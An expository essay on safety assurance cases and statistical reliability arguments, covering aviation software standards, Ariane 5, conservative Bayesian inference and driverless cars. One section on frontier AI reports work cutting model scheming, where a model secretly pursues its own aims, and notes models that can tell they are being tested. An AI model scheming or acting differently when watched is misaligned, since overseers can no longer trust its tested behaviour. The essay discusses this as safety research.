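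Testing cannot justify the step from Level A to 10⁻⁹ per hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and even a thousand copies of the system running day and night would need 114 years. Confidence in the software does not justify the step either. The regulations seem to assume that a system with a dangerous fault will fail. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that engineers would then have to be 99.9999999% sure that the software had no such fault, and call this "completely implausible". They cite a 1991 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli and conclude that no credible figures for the chance of a fault and the chance of failure given a fault lead to 10⁻⁹ per hour.

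Regulators treat the figure more loosely than this calculation suggests, describing it as an aid to engineering judgement. Their basic requirement is that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby think that confidence in the absence of faults, together with experience of safe flight, can support this requirement through a statistical theory of reliability. But they worked out this explanation long after regulators had begun to rely on the guidelines.

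The best direct support for Level A is probably the safety record of modern aircraft, but the guidelines are only part of the reason for that record. Aircraft also have redundant control systems, airlines report incidents, investigators study them, and regulators order repairs or ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. (Bloomfield and Rushby say that Boeing had followed neither the letter nor the spirit of established safety requirements.) A company that developed a surgical robot by Level A methods and claimed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ would be relying on a safety record that these other arrangements helped to produce, and hospitals may have nothing like them.

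As a theory, DO-178C specifies in detail the evidence that developers need but gives little explanation of why that evidence is enough. Varadarajan and colleagues complain that such standards hide their rationale from the people who have to follow them. For example, one DO-178C objective is software load control, which means loading the right files into the aircraft "with appropriate safeguards". Bloomfield and Rushby would like a theory to explain which safeguards are required and how engineers can achieve them.

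More generally, they want standards bodies to provide theories instead of guidelines. A developer who knew the reason for an objective could show that a new method achieves the same thing, and a reviewer could recognise when the reason does not apply to a system. Such theories might be hard to get through a committee, because experts can agree on a list of objectives while having different reasons for each item, and they would have to settle those differences to agree on a theory.

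### Objections to reuse

Bloomfield himself raises some of the most serious doubts about reuse. In *Understanding* he worries that automatic assembly will produce arguments that are coherent but detached from how the system really operates. An author can fill in the blanks of a pattern without thinking much about the system, and the result may look as good as a case that took months of thought. Reviewers often gain unexpected insights by discussing and challenging an argument, and he fears they will gain fewer if it reaches them already finished. Reuse may not even save them time, because checking a theory can take as much understanding as reviewing the case directly.

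The reputation of a theory can make this worse. A reviewer who sees the word "pre-certified" has a reason not to examine the theory closely. People also tend to think they understand complicated things until they are asked to explain them step by step, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Suppose the experts who wrote a theory of braking had worked only in a dry climate and never thought to mention wet roads. Every case that used the theory would share the hidden assumption that roads are dry. If ten teams of reviewers accepted those cases, their agreement would be weak evidence, since all ten would be trusting the same experts.

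Defenders of reuse can reply that case authors already copy arguments from old cases, often without recording the assumptions behind them. A theory has a place for those assumptions in its side-claims and preconditions. A theory that twenty projects will use also merits much more thorough examination than one that a single project will use, and a correction can reach all twenty. This reply is convincing for an established theory whose users report problems, but much weaker for a new theory with one or two users, which is supported by little except its authors' reputation.

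Bloomfield also suggests ways to check that reviewers understand what they approve. An organisation could slip a plausible but flawed argument into the review, ask reviewers to retell a formal argument as a story, or make them defend the case without help from the software. He presents these as ideas for further work, and how well they would work in practice is not yet known.

### What frontier AI has and lacks

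Frontier AI has more argument patterns than accepted theories. Since 2024 the UK AI Security Institute and others have published templates and sketches of safety cases. One is an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks, and another is an argument that safeguards would keep a model under control even if it tried to cause harm. Feakins and colleagues object that in one of these arguments the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, without an explanation of why the evidence supports it. A theory would supply that explanation.

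Some theories from other fields can carry over. The ordinary software around a model, such as a program that logs its actions, is open to the usual methods of testing and static analysis. Feakins and colleagues also expect hazard analysis and risk assessment to transfer, but they doubt that formal methods can cope with large general-purpose neural networks. In early 2026 they found that frontier AI lacked standards comparable to those of older industries:

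| What developers need | Established industries | Frontier AI in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A set of hazards to address | A long tradition of hazard analysis | No clear agreement on which hazardous events to include |
| Levels that show how much safety work is enough | Levels based on industry standards, such as those in ISO 26262 | Levels that developers set for themselves, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels |
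| Detailed safety requirements | Derived from regulations and standards | No equivalent source, though research on standards is under way |
| Argument patterns | A large literature | A growing literature |

Feakins and colleagues suggest that the AI industry could benefit from shared levels like those for cars, though they note that engineers have long had reservations about such levels. The history of Level A is a reason for caution. A committee could agree on the levels and the work each requires without anybody being able to say why that work makes a catastrophe sufficiently unlikely. Aviation had decades of flights to show that its methods were working, but frontier model developers have no comparable record, and a new model may differ a great deal from the last one.

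Feakins and colleagues report that OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research used a training method called deliberative alignment to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. This supports a measured claim about the model's behaviour in tests. Developers would need an accepted theory of how behaviour in tests relates to behaviour in service to reach a useful claim about the latter, and the theory would have to cover what happens when a model can tell it is being tested. That theory is missing, so each developer has to make up the connection for its own case, much as the engineers made up their theory of sound testing.

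Researchers also disagree about whether shared theories should become rules. Clymer and colleagues, who wrote an influential early paper on safety cases for AI, proposed turning the arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of a safety case, which should change with the system and its context. Bloomfield and Rushby's theories could offer a middle way, since a developer has to show that a theory fits the system before using it and can argue for something else if it does not. But if regulators accepted only cases built from an approved list of theories, developers would have to treat the list as a set of rules, even for models its authors had not anticipated.

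## What the main argument must show before it relies on a theory

A theory can be correct and still not support the claim based on it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require the main argument to show that the theory is appropriate and its instantiation is sound, even when the theory is pre-certified. Reviewers can then concentrate on the choice of theories and the "glue logic" that joins them.

"Appropriate" and "sound" cover several separate claims, and an author can get most of them right and one wrong. The conditions that Bloomfield, Rushby and their collaborators state in various places come to seven duties:

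1. The theory is credible.
2. It fits this system and its context.
3. Its preconditions hold.
4. The author has filled in its blanks correctly.
5. Its remaining side-claims have support.
6. The evidence is genuine, relevant and weighty enough.
7. The theory does not contradict another theory in the same case.

### A credible theory that fits the system

An author can defend a theory's credibility by citing who wrote it, who reviewed it and where it has been used, but past use is easy to overrate. Suppose a theory of code review predicts that two reviewers will find nine out of ten faults. Even if twenty projects have relied on it, only those that counted the faults found later have tested the prediction. An author may also use a new theory, provided somebody assesses it first. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) propose that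 a claim resting on a theory should inherit whatever assessment the theory has, and should count as unsupported if the theory has none.

A credible theory may cover different conditions from those in the main argument. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, return to Tim, who wants to drive his friend to a game, and suppose that his licence comes from a different state. The licence is real, but Tim earned it under another state's rules. This may not matter, since two states can have nearly the same rules. The difference matters only if the theory depends on it, so the argument's author has to check the theory's assumptions one by one. For example, the author can ignore the colour of Tim's car but has to account for a change from dry roads to ice.

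### Why preconditions come first

Honeywell developed CLEAR, a notation for software requirements that comes with its own tools. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a theory for using these tools to establish that a set of requirements is correct. The theory's top claim is "requirements for x are correct", where x might be the safety monitor of the ArduCopter drone.

An author might plan the whole case around this theory and train a team to use the tools before discovering that a supplier wrote the requirements in ordinary English. The theory would then be the wrong choice, and the work would be wasted. The theory's developers can prevent this by making "the requirements for x are in CLEAR" a precondition.

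Bloomfield and Rushby check preconditions first to avoid wasted effort, but a failed precondition can also make later results misleading. *Consistent Logical Automated Reasoning for Integrated System Software Assurance (CLARISSA)* diagrams a testing theory from the same project, in which a tool called Text2Test generates test cases from requirements written in CLEAR. The test results then support the claim that the code conforms to the requirements. If half of the requirements were in ordinary English and the tool skipped them, the program could pass every test without being tested against that half.

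The best candidates for preconditions are side-claims that are easy to check and that rule out using the theory if they are false. For example, anyone who knows CLEAR can quickly see whether a document uses it. Some preconditions are harder to check, such as the one for the theory of MC/DC testing, which requires a separate analysis to show that the tests cover all the requirements. A precondition can also stop being true. If someone later adds requirements in ordinary English, the CLEAR theory no longer applies to the whole set, so developers should check preconditions again after each change.

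### Blanks, side-claims and evidence

An author can fill a blank with the right kind of thing but the wrong instance. In the theory of static analysis that Varadarajan and colleagues used for the drone, for example, an author might enter the code of last month's release. The argument would still read well, but it would be about a program that the drone will not run. Another blank records whether the tool analysed source code or binary code, the form that the computer runs. An engineer who analysed the source but entered "binary" would be making a claim about a compiled program that nobody had examined.

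*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) distinguishes side-claims that need support only once from those that need it for each use. It does so for templates that involve model checking, in which a tool checks whether a model of a system satisfies a specification. Someone using such a template has to justify the query, the engine that runs it, the specification and the model checker. Support for the engine and the checker can be reused in every later case, but the query and the specification depend on the particular use. Even a model checker that has worked correctly many times can't ensure that a new specification includes the main hazard.

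Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases*, uses a car's annual inspection certificate as an everyday example of evidence, in this case for the claim that the car is roadworthy. Anyone can check on a British government website that the certificate is genuine, and the registration number shows whether it belongs to this car. Stroud's slides contain two certificates, one of which had expired eleven days before the talk. The other is in date and records a pass, but the inspector also noted a nail in one tyre and a cracked rear lamp. An owner who reported only the pass would leave out defects that bear on the claim.

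Test results need similar details, including the test oracle, the platform, and the versions of the requirements and software. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest binding these details to the results with a cryptographic checksum, which would reveal any later change.

Genuine and relevant evidence may still be too weak. One way to judge its weight, due to I. J. Good, is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)],

which compares how likely the evidence E is if the useful claim C is true with how likely it is if C is false. Suppose a sound program would pass a set of tests with probability 0.99. If a faulty program would pass with probability 0.9, the ratio is only 1.1 and its logarithm (to base 10) is about 0.04, so a pass is almost worthless. If a faulty program would pass with probability 0.01, the ratio is 99 and the logarithm is about 2. Engineers rarely know such numbers, and Bloomfield and Rushby are content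 for them to ask the question informally. They also recommend looking for evidence that would still be surprising given what is already known. After many successful tests, another success of the same kind adds little, and static analysis may add more.

### Theories that contradict each other

Two theories can each be sound but incompatible when used in the same case. Murugesan and colleagues give the example of one theory for testing requirements at Level C of the aviation guidelines and another for code coverage at Level A. An author who used both for the same software could not properly conclude that it met Level A, because the tests met only the less demanding Level C. Theories can also make contradictory assumptions. One might assume that two computers fail independently, while another justifies running the same program on both to save effort.

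### How a reviewer attacks the step

A reviewer who doubts that the author has met one of these duties attaches a defeater to the place where the doubt arises:

| Duty | A possible defeater | Where the reviewer attaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Only the company that sells the tool has reviewed the theory | The side-claim that the theory is credible |
| Fit | Tim's licence comes from a state with different rules | The side-claim that the theory suits the case |
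| Preconditions | Three requirements are in ordinary English | The precondition |
| Blanks | The tool analysed last month's release | The claim that names the code |
| Side-claims | The specification leaves out loss of radio contact | The side-claim about the specification |
| Evidence | A faulty program would probably have passed too | The step from the measured claim to the useful claim |
| Compatibility | One theory assumes independent failures, but the computers share a program | The step that combines the two results |

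In the scheme of Bloomfield and colleagues, every claim is true, false or unsupported, and a parent claim is true only if all its subclaims and side-claims are true. If the reviewer is right about the three requirements, the defeater makes the precondition unsupported. The claim that the monitor's requirements are correct then becomes unsupported, along with every claim above it, up to the claim that the drone is fit for purpose.

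None of these claims becomes false. If (W ∧ S) ⊃ C holds and W is false, C may be true or false, so inferring that C is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. All three requirements may be correct even though they are in English. Evidence can directly show that a useful claim is false, as when a test reveals a failure and the claim was that there would be none. But the claim one step further up still only loses its support, since it may be true for some other reason.

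The developers could rewrite the three requirements in CLEAR, or argue for them separately and combine the results. They might also find that the reviewer was mistaken, perhaps because the three sentences were explanatory comments. They would then record this as a second defeater against the first. If the second defeater held up, the precondition would count as supported again.

Clarissa assumes that every step is sound until somebody attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to having reviewers tick a box, because a defeater records the reason for a doubt. But a step that ten experts examined and accepted looks the same as one that nobody read, so the absence of open defeaters means little unless people have looked hard for them. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers bring in outsiders specifically to find flaws.

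### What a machine can check

Software can check some of these duties. In the method of Murugesan and colleagues, the person writing the assurance case describes each claim as an object that has a property in an environment. In the claim "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", the object is the software and the property is fitness for purpose. A plug-in translates the whole case into a logic program, in which evidence becomes facts, argument steps become rules and the top claim becomes a query. The s(CASP) reasoning engine then tries to derive the top claim. If it fails, the user can run the negation of the query to get an explanation, such as an unresolved defeater.

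The engine checks an author's use of a theory by comparing the case with the theory's template. The properties must match, and the author must fill each blank with an object or environment of the right type from a predefined list. If last month's release is on that list, the engine will not detect that an author has named it instead of the current one.

To find contradictions between theories, people first write rules that name the combinations to avoid, such as Level C testing with Level A coverage. The engine then searches the case for those combinations, so it can find only the contradictions that somebody has foreseen.

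Murugesan and colleagues tried the method on the ArduCopter case. One of their rules required every assessment of the drone to be complete, and the engine reported that the security assessment lacked this property. They also wrote the rule about Levels A and C for this case, but they describe no clash between the drone's theories. They mention positive feedback from people who write and evaluate cases. A count of the errors the method caught and missed would be stronger evidence that it improves on careful reading.

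People still have to make much of the judgement. The engine treats "safe" and "hazardous" as labels, which conflict only because a person has written a rule saying so. Experts also have to write the rules for how much evidence is enough. Under one rule for the drone, testing conforms to the aviation guidelines only if the tests cover the requirements, the program passes them, and they exercise the structure of the code. The engine can confirm that the case contains all three claims, but it cannot confirm that the tests were good. It also cannot judge whether a theory is credible or whether a new context is similar enough to an old one.

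Authors found it tedious to enter the object, property and environment for every claim, so Bloomfield and Rushby now describe using a language model to translate claims into logic before s(CASP) checks them. The translation can introduce errors. If the model gives two different environments the same name, s(CASP) cannot detect the mismatch. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) notes that research on automated evaluation has paid little attention to explainability and bias. s(CASP) does provide an explanation of how it reached each answer, but that explanation does not cover the translation.

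### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Its alignment function was useful only before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly if they halted it in the last few seconds. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it anyway, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

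The alignment function calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it into a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large. The conversion failed, and the computer shut down, as its specification required. The backup computer, which ran the same software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main flight computer then received diagnostic data and processed it as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart under the aerodynamic load.

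As a substitution step, the reasoning for keeping the software looks like this:

- Subclaim S: the software works correctly in all the conditions that arise on Ariane 4 flights.
- Parent claim C: the software will work correctly on Ariane 5 flights.
- Side-claim W: Ariane 5 flights will not take the software outside the conditions that arise on Ariane 4 flights.

The property stays the same, the software is practically the same, and the environment changes. For the error that destroyed the rocket, S was true. On Ariane 4 the horizontal bias could not reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight, and the margin was adequate. But W was false. To rule out this failure, the engineers could have relied on a weaker side-claim, that the horizontal bias would stay within the 16-bit range while the alignment function ran, but that claim was also false.

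A false side-claim is easy to spot after an explosion. The Inquiry Board acknowledged that such errors are hard to find and that the programme's reviews had dealt with thousands of problems. A vague side-claim that Ariane 5 was "similar enough" to Ariane 4 might well have passed review. But the engineers had already identified seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four and left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning, which the source code did not mention. If the engineers had written a side-claim for each of the three variables, a reviewer could have asked for the highest value each would reach on an Ariane 5 flight.

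The programme also lacked a stated precondition, because the specification of the inertial reference system did not give the limits on its use that followed from how its software worked. The Board thought that such a statement should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. Here it might have read "do not run the alignment function in flight if horizontal bias can exceed 32,767", which would have given anyone planning the new trajectory a number to check it against.

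The test evidence was genuine but did not cover the new conditions. Engineers tested the inertial reference system rigorously on its own, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of its specification. Tests of the whole flight control system did include Ariane 5 trajectories, but they used simulators in place of the real inertial units, partly because engineers considered the units fully qualified by the earlier tests. A ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault, and simulations after the accident reproduced it.

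The argument for the backup computer relied on another substitution, from "there are two units" to "at least one will keep working". Its side-claim is that whatever stops one unit will leave the other running. That claim is reasonable for random hardware faults, which were the programme's main concern, but not for a design error in software that both units share. The Board noted that the computers were healthy when they shut down.

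A logic program might have caught the main mistake, but only if whoever wrote it had entered the Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 trajectories as different environments instead of entering both as "ascent".

Under one of the corrective measures listed in the European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996), equipment engineers would report how their equipment behaves, both normally and when it fails, and system engineers would tell them how it would be used in flight. Either exchange could have revealed the false side-claim. Even a hundred more successful Ariane 4 flights could not have done so, because they would have added support for S, which was already true, without providing any evidence about W.

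## From a record of safe operation to future reliability

Ariane 5 failed because its software met conditions that Ariane 4 had never produced. Even when conditions stay the same and a system has worked every time so far, people tend to read too much into its record. Statisticians have worked out fairly exactly how strong a conclusion such a record supports.

The measured claim is that a system has met n demands, or run for n hours, without a failure. A demand is an occasion when the system must act, such as an emergency reactor shutdown. The useful claim is that failures will be rare in future. It may set a limit on the probability of failure per demand, or give the probability that the system will get through a stated period, such as the next year, without a failure.

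### What the record supports by itself

Let p be the probability of failure on each demand, and suppose that the demands are independent. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is then about 3/n. If p were any larger, a clean record would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper confidence limit on p. After 3,000 demands without failure, for example, the limit is 1 in 1,000.

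Engineers at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, relied on this theory. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that the engineers tested the station's computer-based protection system on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. For 95% confidence, 3,000 demands would have been enough, and for 99%, about 4,600.

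The limit is not an estimate of p. A system that never fails could produce the same record as one that fails three times in every n demands, though the second would need some luck. To predict what will happen next, an assessor has to say how plausible each value of p was before the trials. This is called a prior distribution, and Bayesian inference is the method of updating it with the results. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first (a uniform prior), the probability of n more successes after n successes is

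∫(1 − p)²ⁿ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(2n + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For n = 1,000 this is 1,001/2,001, or just over one half. So a system that has survived a thousand demands has only about an even chance of surviving another thousand, if the record is all the assessor has to go on.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for systems that run continuously. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. This is the 114,000 years already mentioned for Level A software, which Bloomfield and Rushby round to 115,000. Achieving 95% confidence in a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take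 three times as long, by the 3/n rule.

A different prior does not help much unless it is already very favourable. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and a test that finds no failure in 1,000 hours. Under one prior that would just meet the requirement after the test, the chance was already about 46% before it.

Engineers can also find and fix faults during testing, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

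### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bloomfield and Rushby use a statistical theory called conservative Bayesian inference to explain why regulators can accept aircraft software. The theory combines confidence that the software has no faults with its record of operation, and assessors don't have to provide more detail than they can justify.

Assessors start with P, the probability that the system has no critical faults at all. They base it on how the developers built and checked the system. A faultless system never fails, however long it runs. If a faulty one fails with probability q on each demand, the chance of surviving n demands is

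P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, see this as the link between software standards and low failure rates. Inspections and proofs provide little evidence of how often a program fails, but they can give confidence that it has no faults, and this confidence holds for the whole life of a fleet.

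P alone would not satisfy most regulators or passengers. Strigini (2025) supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. Someone who boards a new model would then face a risk of about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the bad 10%. Operation without failure reduces this risk by making it less likely that the model is one of the bad ones.

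How much it helps depends on q, and assessors seldom have any basis for a prior distribution over q. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts in critical software see few products and rarely learn their true failure rates. So Strigini and Povyakalo ask assessors only for P and assume the worst prior distribution over q. They prove that this prior puts all the remaining probability on a single value of q, which a computer can search for.

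Suppose that P is 95%, the system has passed n trials, and it now has to pass 10n more. Imagine 1,000 such systems, of which 950 are faultless and 50 are faulty, and let n be large:

| Chance of failure per trial, if faulty | Faulty systems that pass the first n trials | Of these, how many fail in the next 10n | Share of all surviving systems that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/n | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.3% |
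| 1/n | 18.4 | 18.4 | 1.9% |
| 0.243/n | 39.2 | 35.8 | 3.6% |
| 0.01/n | 49.5 | 4.7 | 0.5% |

Serious faults usually reveal themselves in the first n trials, and very mild ones will probably stay hidden through the next 10n as well. The greatest danger comes from faults in between. In general, if x = (1 − q)ⁿ and the system has to pass kn more trials, the chance of failure is

(1 − P)(x − xᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P)x).

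For P = 0.95 and k = 10, this is largest when x is about 0.784, which gives 0.0358/0.989, or 3.6%. The system therefore has at least a 96.4% chance of passing ten times as many further trials as it has already passed. With a uniform prior and no other information, the chance would be about 1 in 11.

If an assessor keeps the 95% but puts a uniform prior on q for the other 5%, the prediction becomes far more optimistic than the worst case. After 1,000 trials without failure, this prior puts the chance of failure in the next 10,000 at about 0.005%, more than 700 times lower than the worst case. The prior looks cautious because it implies that a faulty system would fail on half of its demands on average, but systems that bad hardly ever survive the trials, so a clean record nearly rules them out. Strigini and Povyakalo use the same comparison to warn that a prior can be pessimistic before the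 evidence and optimistic afterwards. For the same reason, the worst case for one prediction is not necessarily the worst case for another, so an author cannot reuse it to answer a different question.

The guarantee disappears if P is zero, because the worst prior could then put all its weight on a system that nearly always fails. A thousand successes would be extremely unlikely under that prior, but they couldn't shift belief towards a better system, because Bayesian inference can only move belief between possibilities the prior allows. The worst-case probability of a future failure is then arbitrarily close to 1. By contrast, the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor can justify specifying more of the prior, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

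### Where the prior comes from

The theory thus replaces an impossible test with a difficult side-claim, that the probability of no critical faults is 95%, or whatever figure the author uses. An assessor can support this claim by looking at earlier products of the same method. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that the next product will succeed as (n + 1)/(n + 2), if all n earlier products succeeded and the assessor began with a uniform prior on the method's success rate. Reaching 95% this way takes 18 successes in a row, all from products similar enough to count. They add that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products.

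The earlier products may also contain undiscovered faults, and no amount of use can prove otherwise. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore suggest a weaker claim, that the new system's failure probability is either zero or so small that it adds almost nothing to the risk over the period in question. Long use of the earlier products can support this claim.

Rushby and colleagues proposed asking aviation certifiers to estimate, for example, how many of 100 systems that had met a certain group of DO-178C objectives would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. This would at least put numbers on the beliefs behind certification, but certifiers, like the experts whom Strigini and Povyakalo distrust, have little feedback on such rare events. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases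 where a thorough assessment before operation turned out to be badly wrong.

### Building confidence in stages

Even with a good prior, test flights cannot justify confidence in an airliner type's whole service life. Rushby and colleagues estimate that all aircraft of one type make 100 million to a billion flights over that life, compared with perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification. But at first, regulators need confidence only in the next six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

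Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this idea into a method for deciding how fast to expand a fleet. They calculate a confidence horizon, which is the amount of future operation that the record supports at a chosen level of confidence. The table gives the prior needed for 95% confidence:

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior probability of no critical faults |
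|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 50% |

The record contributes a good deal for shorter horizons, but almost nothing for a horizon a hundred times as long as the record, because the prior then has to be about as high as the desired confidence.

With a prior of 92% and a fleet of constant size, two months without a mishap support a forecast of ten more such months. This horizon is shorter in calendar time if the fleet is growing. When a factory adds cars at a steady rate, the total distance they have driven grows with the square of the time, so the fleet reaches six times the distance in √6 times the time. After one year, the horizon is √6 − 1 years, or about 1.45. If a second factory doubled production after five years, the horizon would drop from 7.2 years to 5.8, and managers could decide beforehand whether that was enough warning.

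If the prior probability that a system is faultless is 92%, its total risk of failure over a series of stages cannot exceed 8%, even if each stage has a 5% risk. This is because a faultless system never fails, however many stages there are. The bound is only as reliable as the prior. A single failure would show that the system was not faultless, and the argument would no longer hold. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, since people normally withdraw a critical product after such a failure, repair it, and assess it again from scratch.

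### The side-claims

The mathematics is sound, so doubts about a particular use of these theories fall mainly on the side-claims. Bishop and Povyakalo list the assumptions in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. With the requirement that the system stay the same, the main ones are as follows:

- The system that will run is the one that produced the record.
- The operational profile, meaning the mix of demands and conditions, is the same in future as it was in the record.
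- The trials are independent, so that one success does not make the next more or less likely.
- Somebody notices and counts every failure.

Conservative Bayesian inference adds the claim that the prior has support from something other than the record.

Some of these assumptions are easy to justify at a reactor. Engineers reset the protection system after each shutdown, which makes successive demands independent, and a failure is easy to recognise because the system does not shut the reactor down when it should. The assumptions are harder to justify elsewhere. Bishop and colleagues treat independence as a tolerable approximation when failures are rare, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the conservative method to trials that may be correlated.

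Counting failures is harder when people decide what gets counted. Developers of driverless cars have often reported disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the software. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that as the software improves and safety drivers come to trust it, they probably become less able to take over when they should. Disengagements could then fall partly because drivers miss some dangerous moments.

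### When the operational profile changes

Bishop and Povyakalo calculated how much a changed profile can weaken a claim. In their example, a protection system faces five kinds of demand and passes 3,000 tests, divided in the proportions expected in service. By the 3/n rule, the limit on its failure probability is 1 in 1,000. One kind makes up 0.2% of demands, so it receives only six tests.

Suppose this kind turns out to make up 10.2% of demands. Six successes cannot rule out a failure probability of 39% on such demands, because (1 − 0.39)⁶ is about 5%. The limit for the whole system becomes 0.102 × 0.39, or about 4%. This is 40 times higher than before, although the system has not changed and the test results were all correct. A simpler approximation that Bishop and Povyakalo recommend for general use gives a factor of 51.

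They propose running extra tests where the profile is uncertain. With 300 more tests of the rare kind, the limit would be about 2.2 in 1,000 even under the new profile. With 300 more tests of every kind, the original limit would hold for any change of up to ten percentage points. A developer can therefore guard against moderate uncertainty with relatively few extra tests, provided somebody has thought of the rare kind of demand and listed it.

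More recently, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) examined how much of an old record still applies after conditions change, in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. They consider a driverless car that has run safely in a city through the winter and will now run there in summer. Developers usually either keep the whole winter record or discard it. The new method instead uses the assessor's confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter.

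In one example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is easier for the car than winter driving, because difficult situations make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter. The assessor also has 80% prior confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving situations. The aim is to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 in summer. A record of 1,000 winter situations without failure supports this claim about as much as 120 in summer would. With 200 summer situations without failure, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises the worst-case confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds little. The numbers are illustrative, and the comparison of difficult situations supports the 90% figure but does not determine it. Still, the example suggests that even an assessor with good reason to think the new conditions are easier should discount the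 old record heavily.

### When a new system replaces the old one

Developers often replace a system with one they believe is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that assigning the new system the old one's reliability can be too optimistic. This can happen even when the assessor is certain that the new system is better, and so might expect any error to be on the side of caution.

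For example, suppose the old system had a 90% chance of being faultless and a 10% chance of failing on half of all demands. The new system also has a 90% chance of being faultless, but if it is faulty it fails on only 1% of demands, so it is no worse than the old one. Now suppose the new system passes ten demands. An assessor who uses the old system's figures as the prior would conclude that any fault would almost certainly have caused a failure by now, and would put the chance of failure on the next demand at about 1 in 18,000. The right answer is about 1 in 1,100, because the new system's milder fault is harder to detect and can easily cause no failures in ten demands.

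Littlewood and colleagues therefore model the assessor's confidence in the improvement. Later work extends this approach to driverless cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a result in which operation before a change, together with prior confidence that the system has no faults, supports stronger claims when there is little data from after the change. The developer must still justify the belief that the change was an improvement, and a software update can introduce a fault of any severity.

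### Driverless-car mileage

Road accidents in the United States kill slightly more than one person per 100 million miles driven. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that a developer would need roughly 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe as this average. The figure again follows from the 3/n rule.

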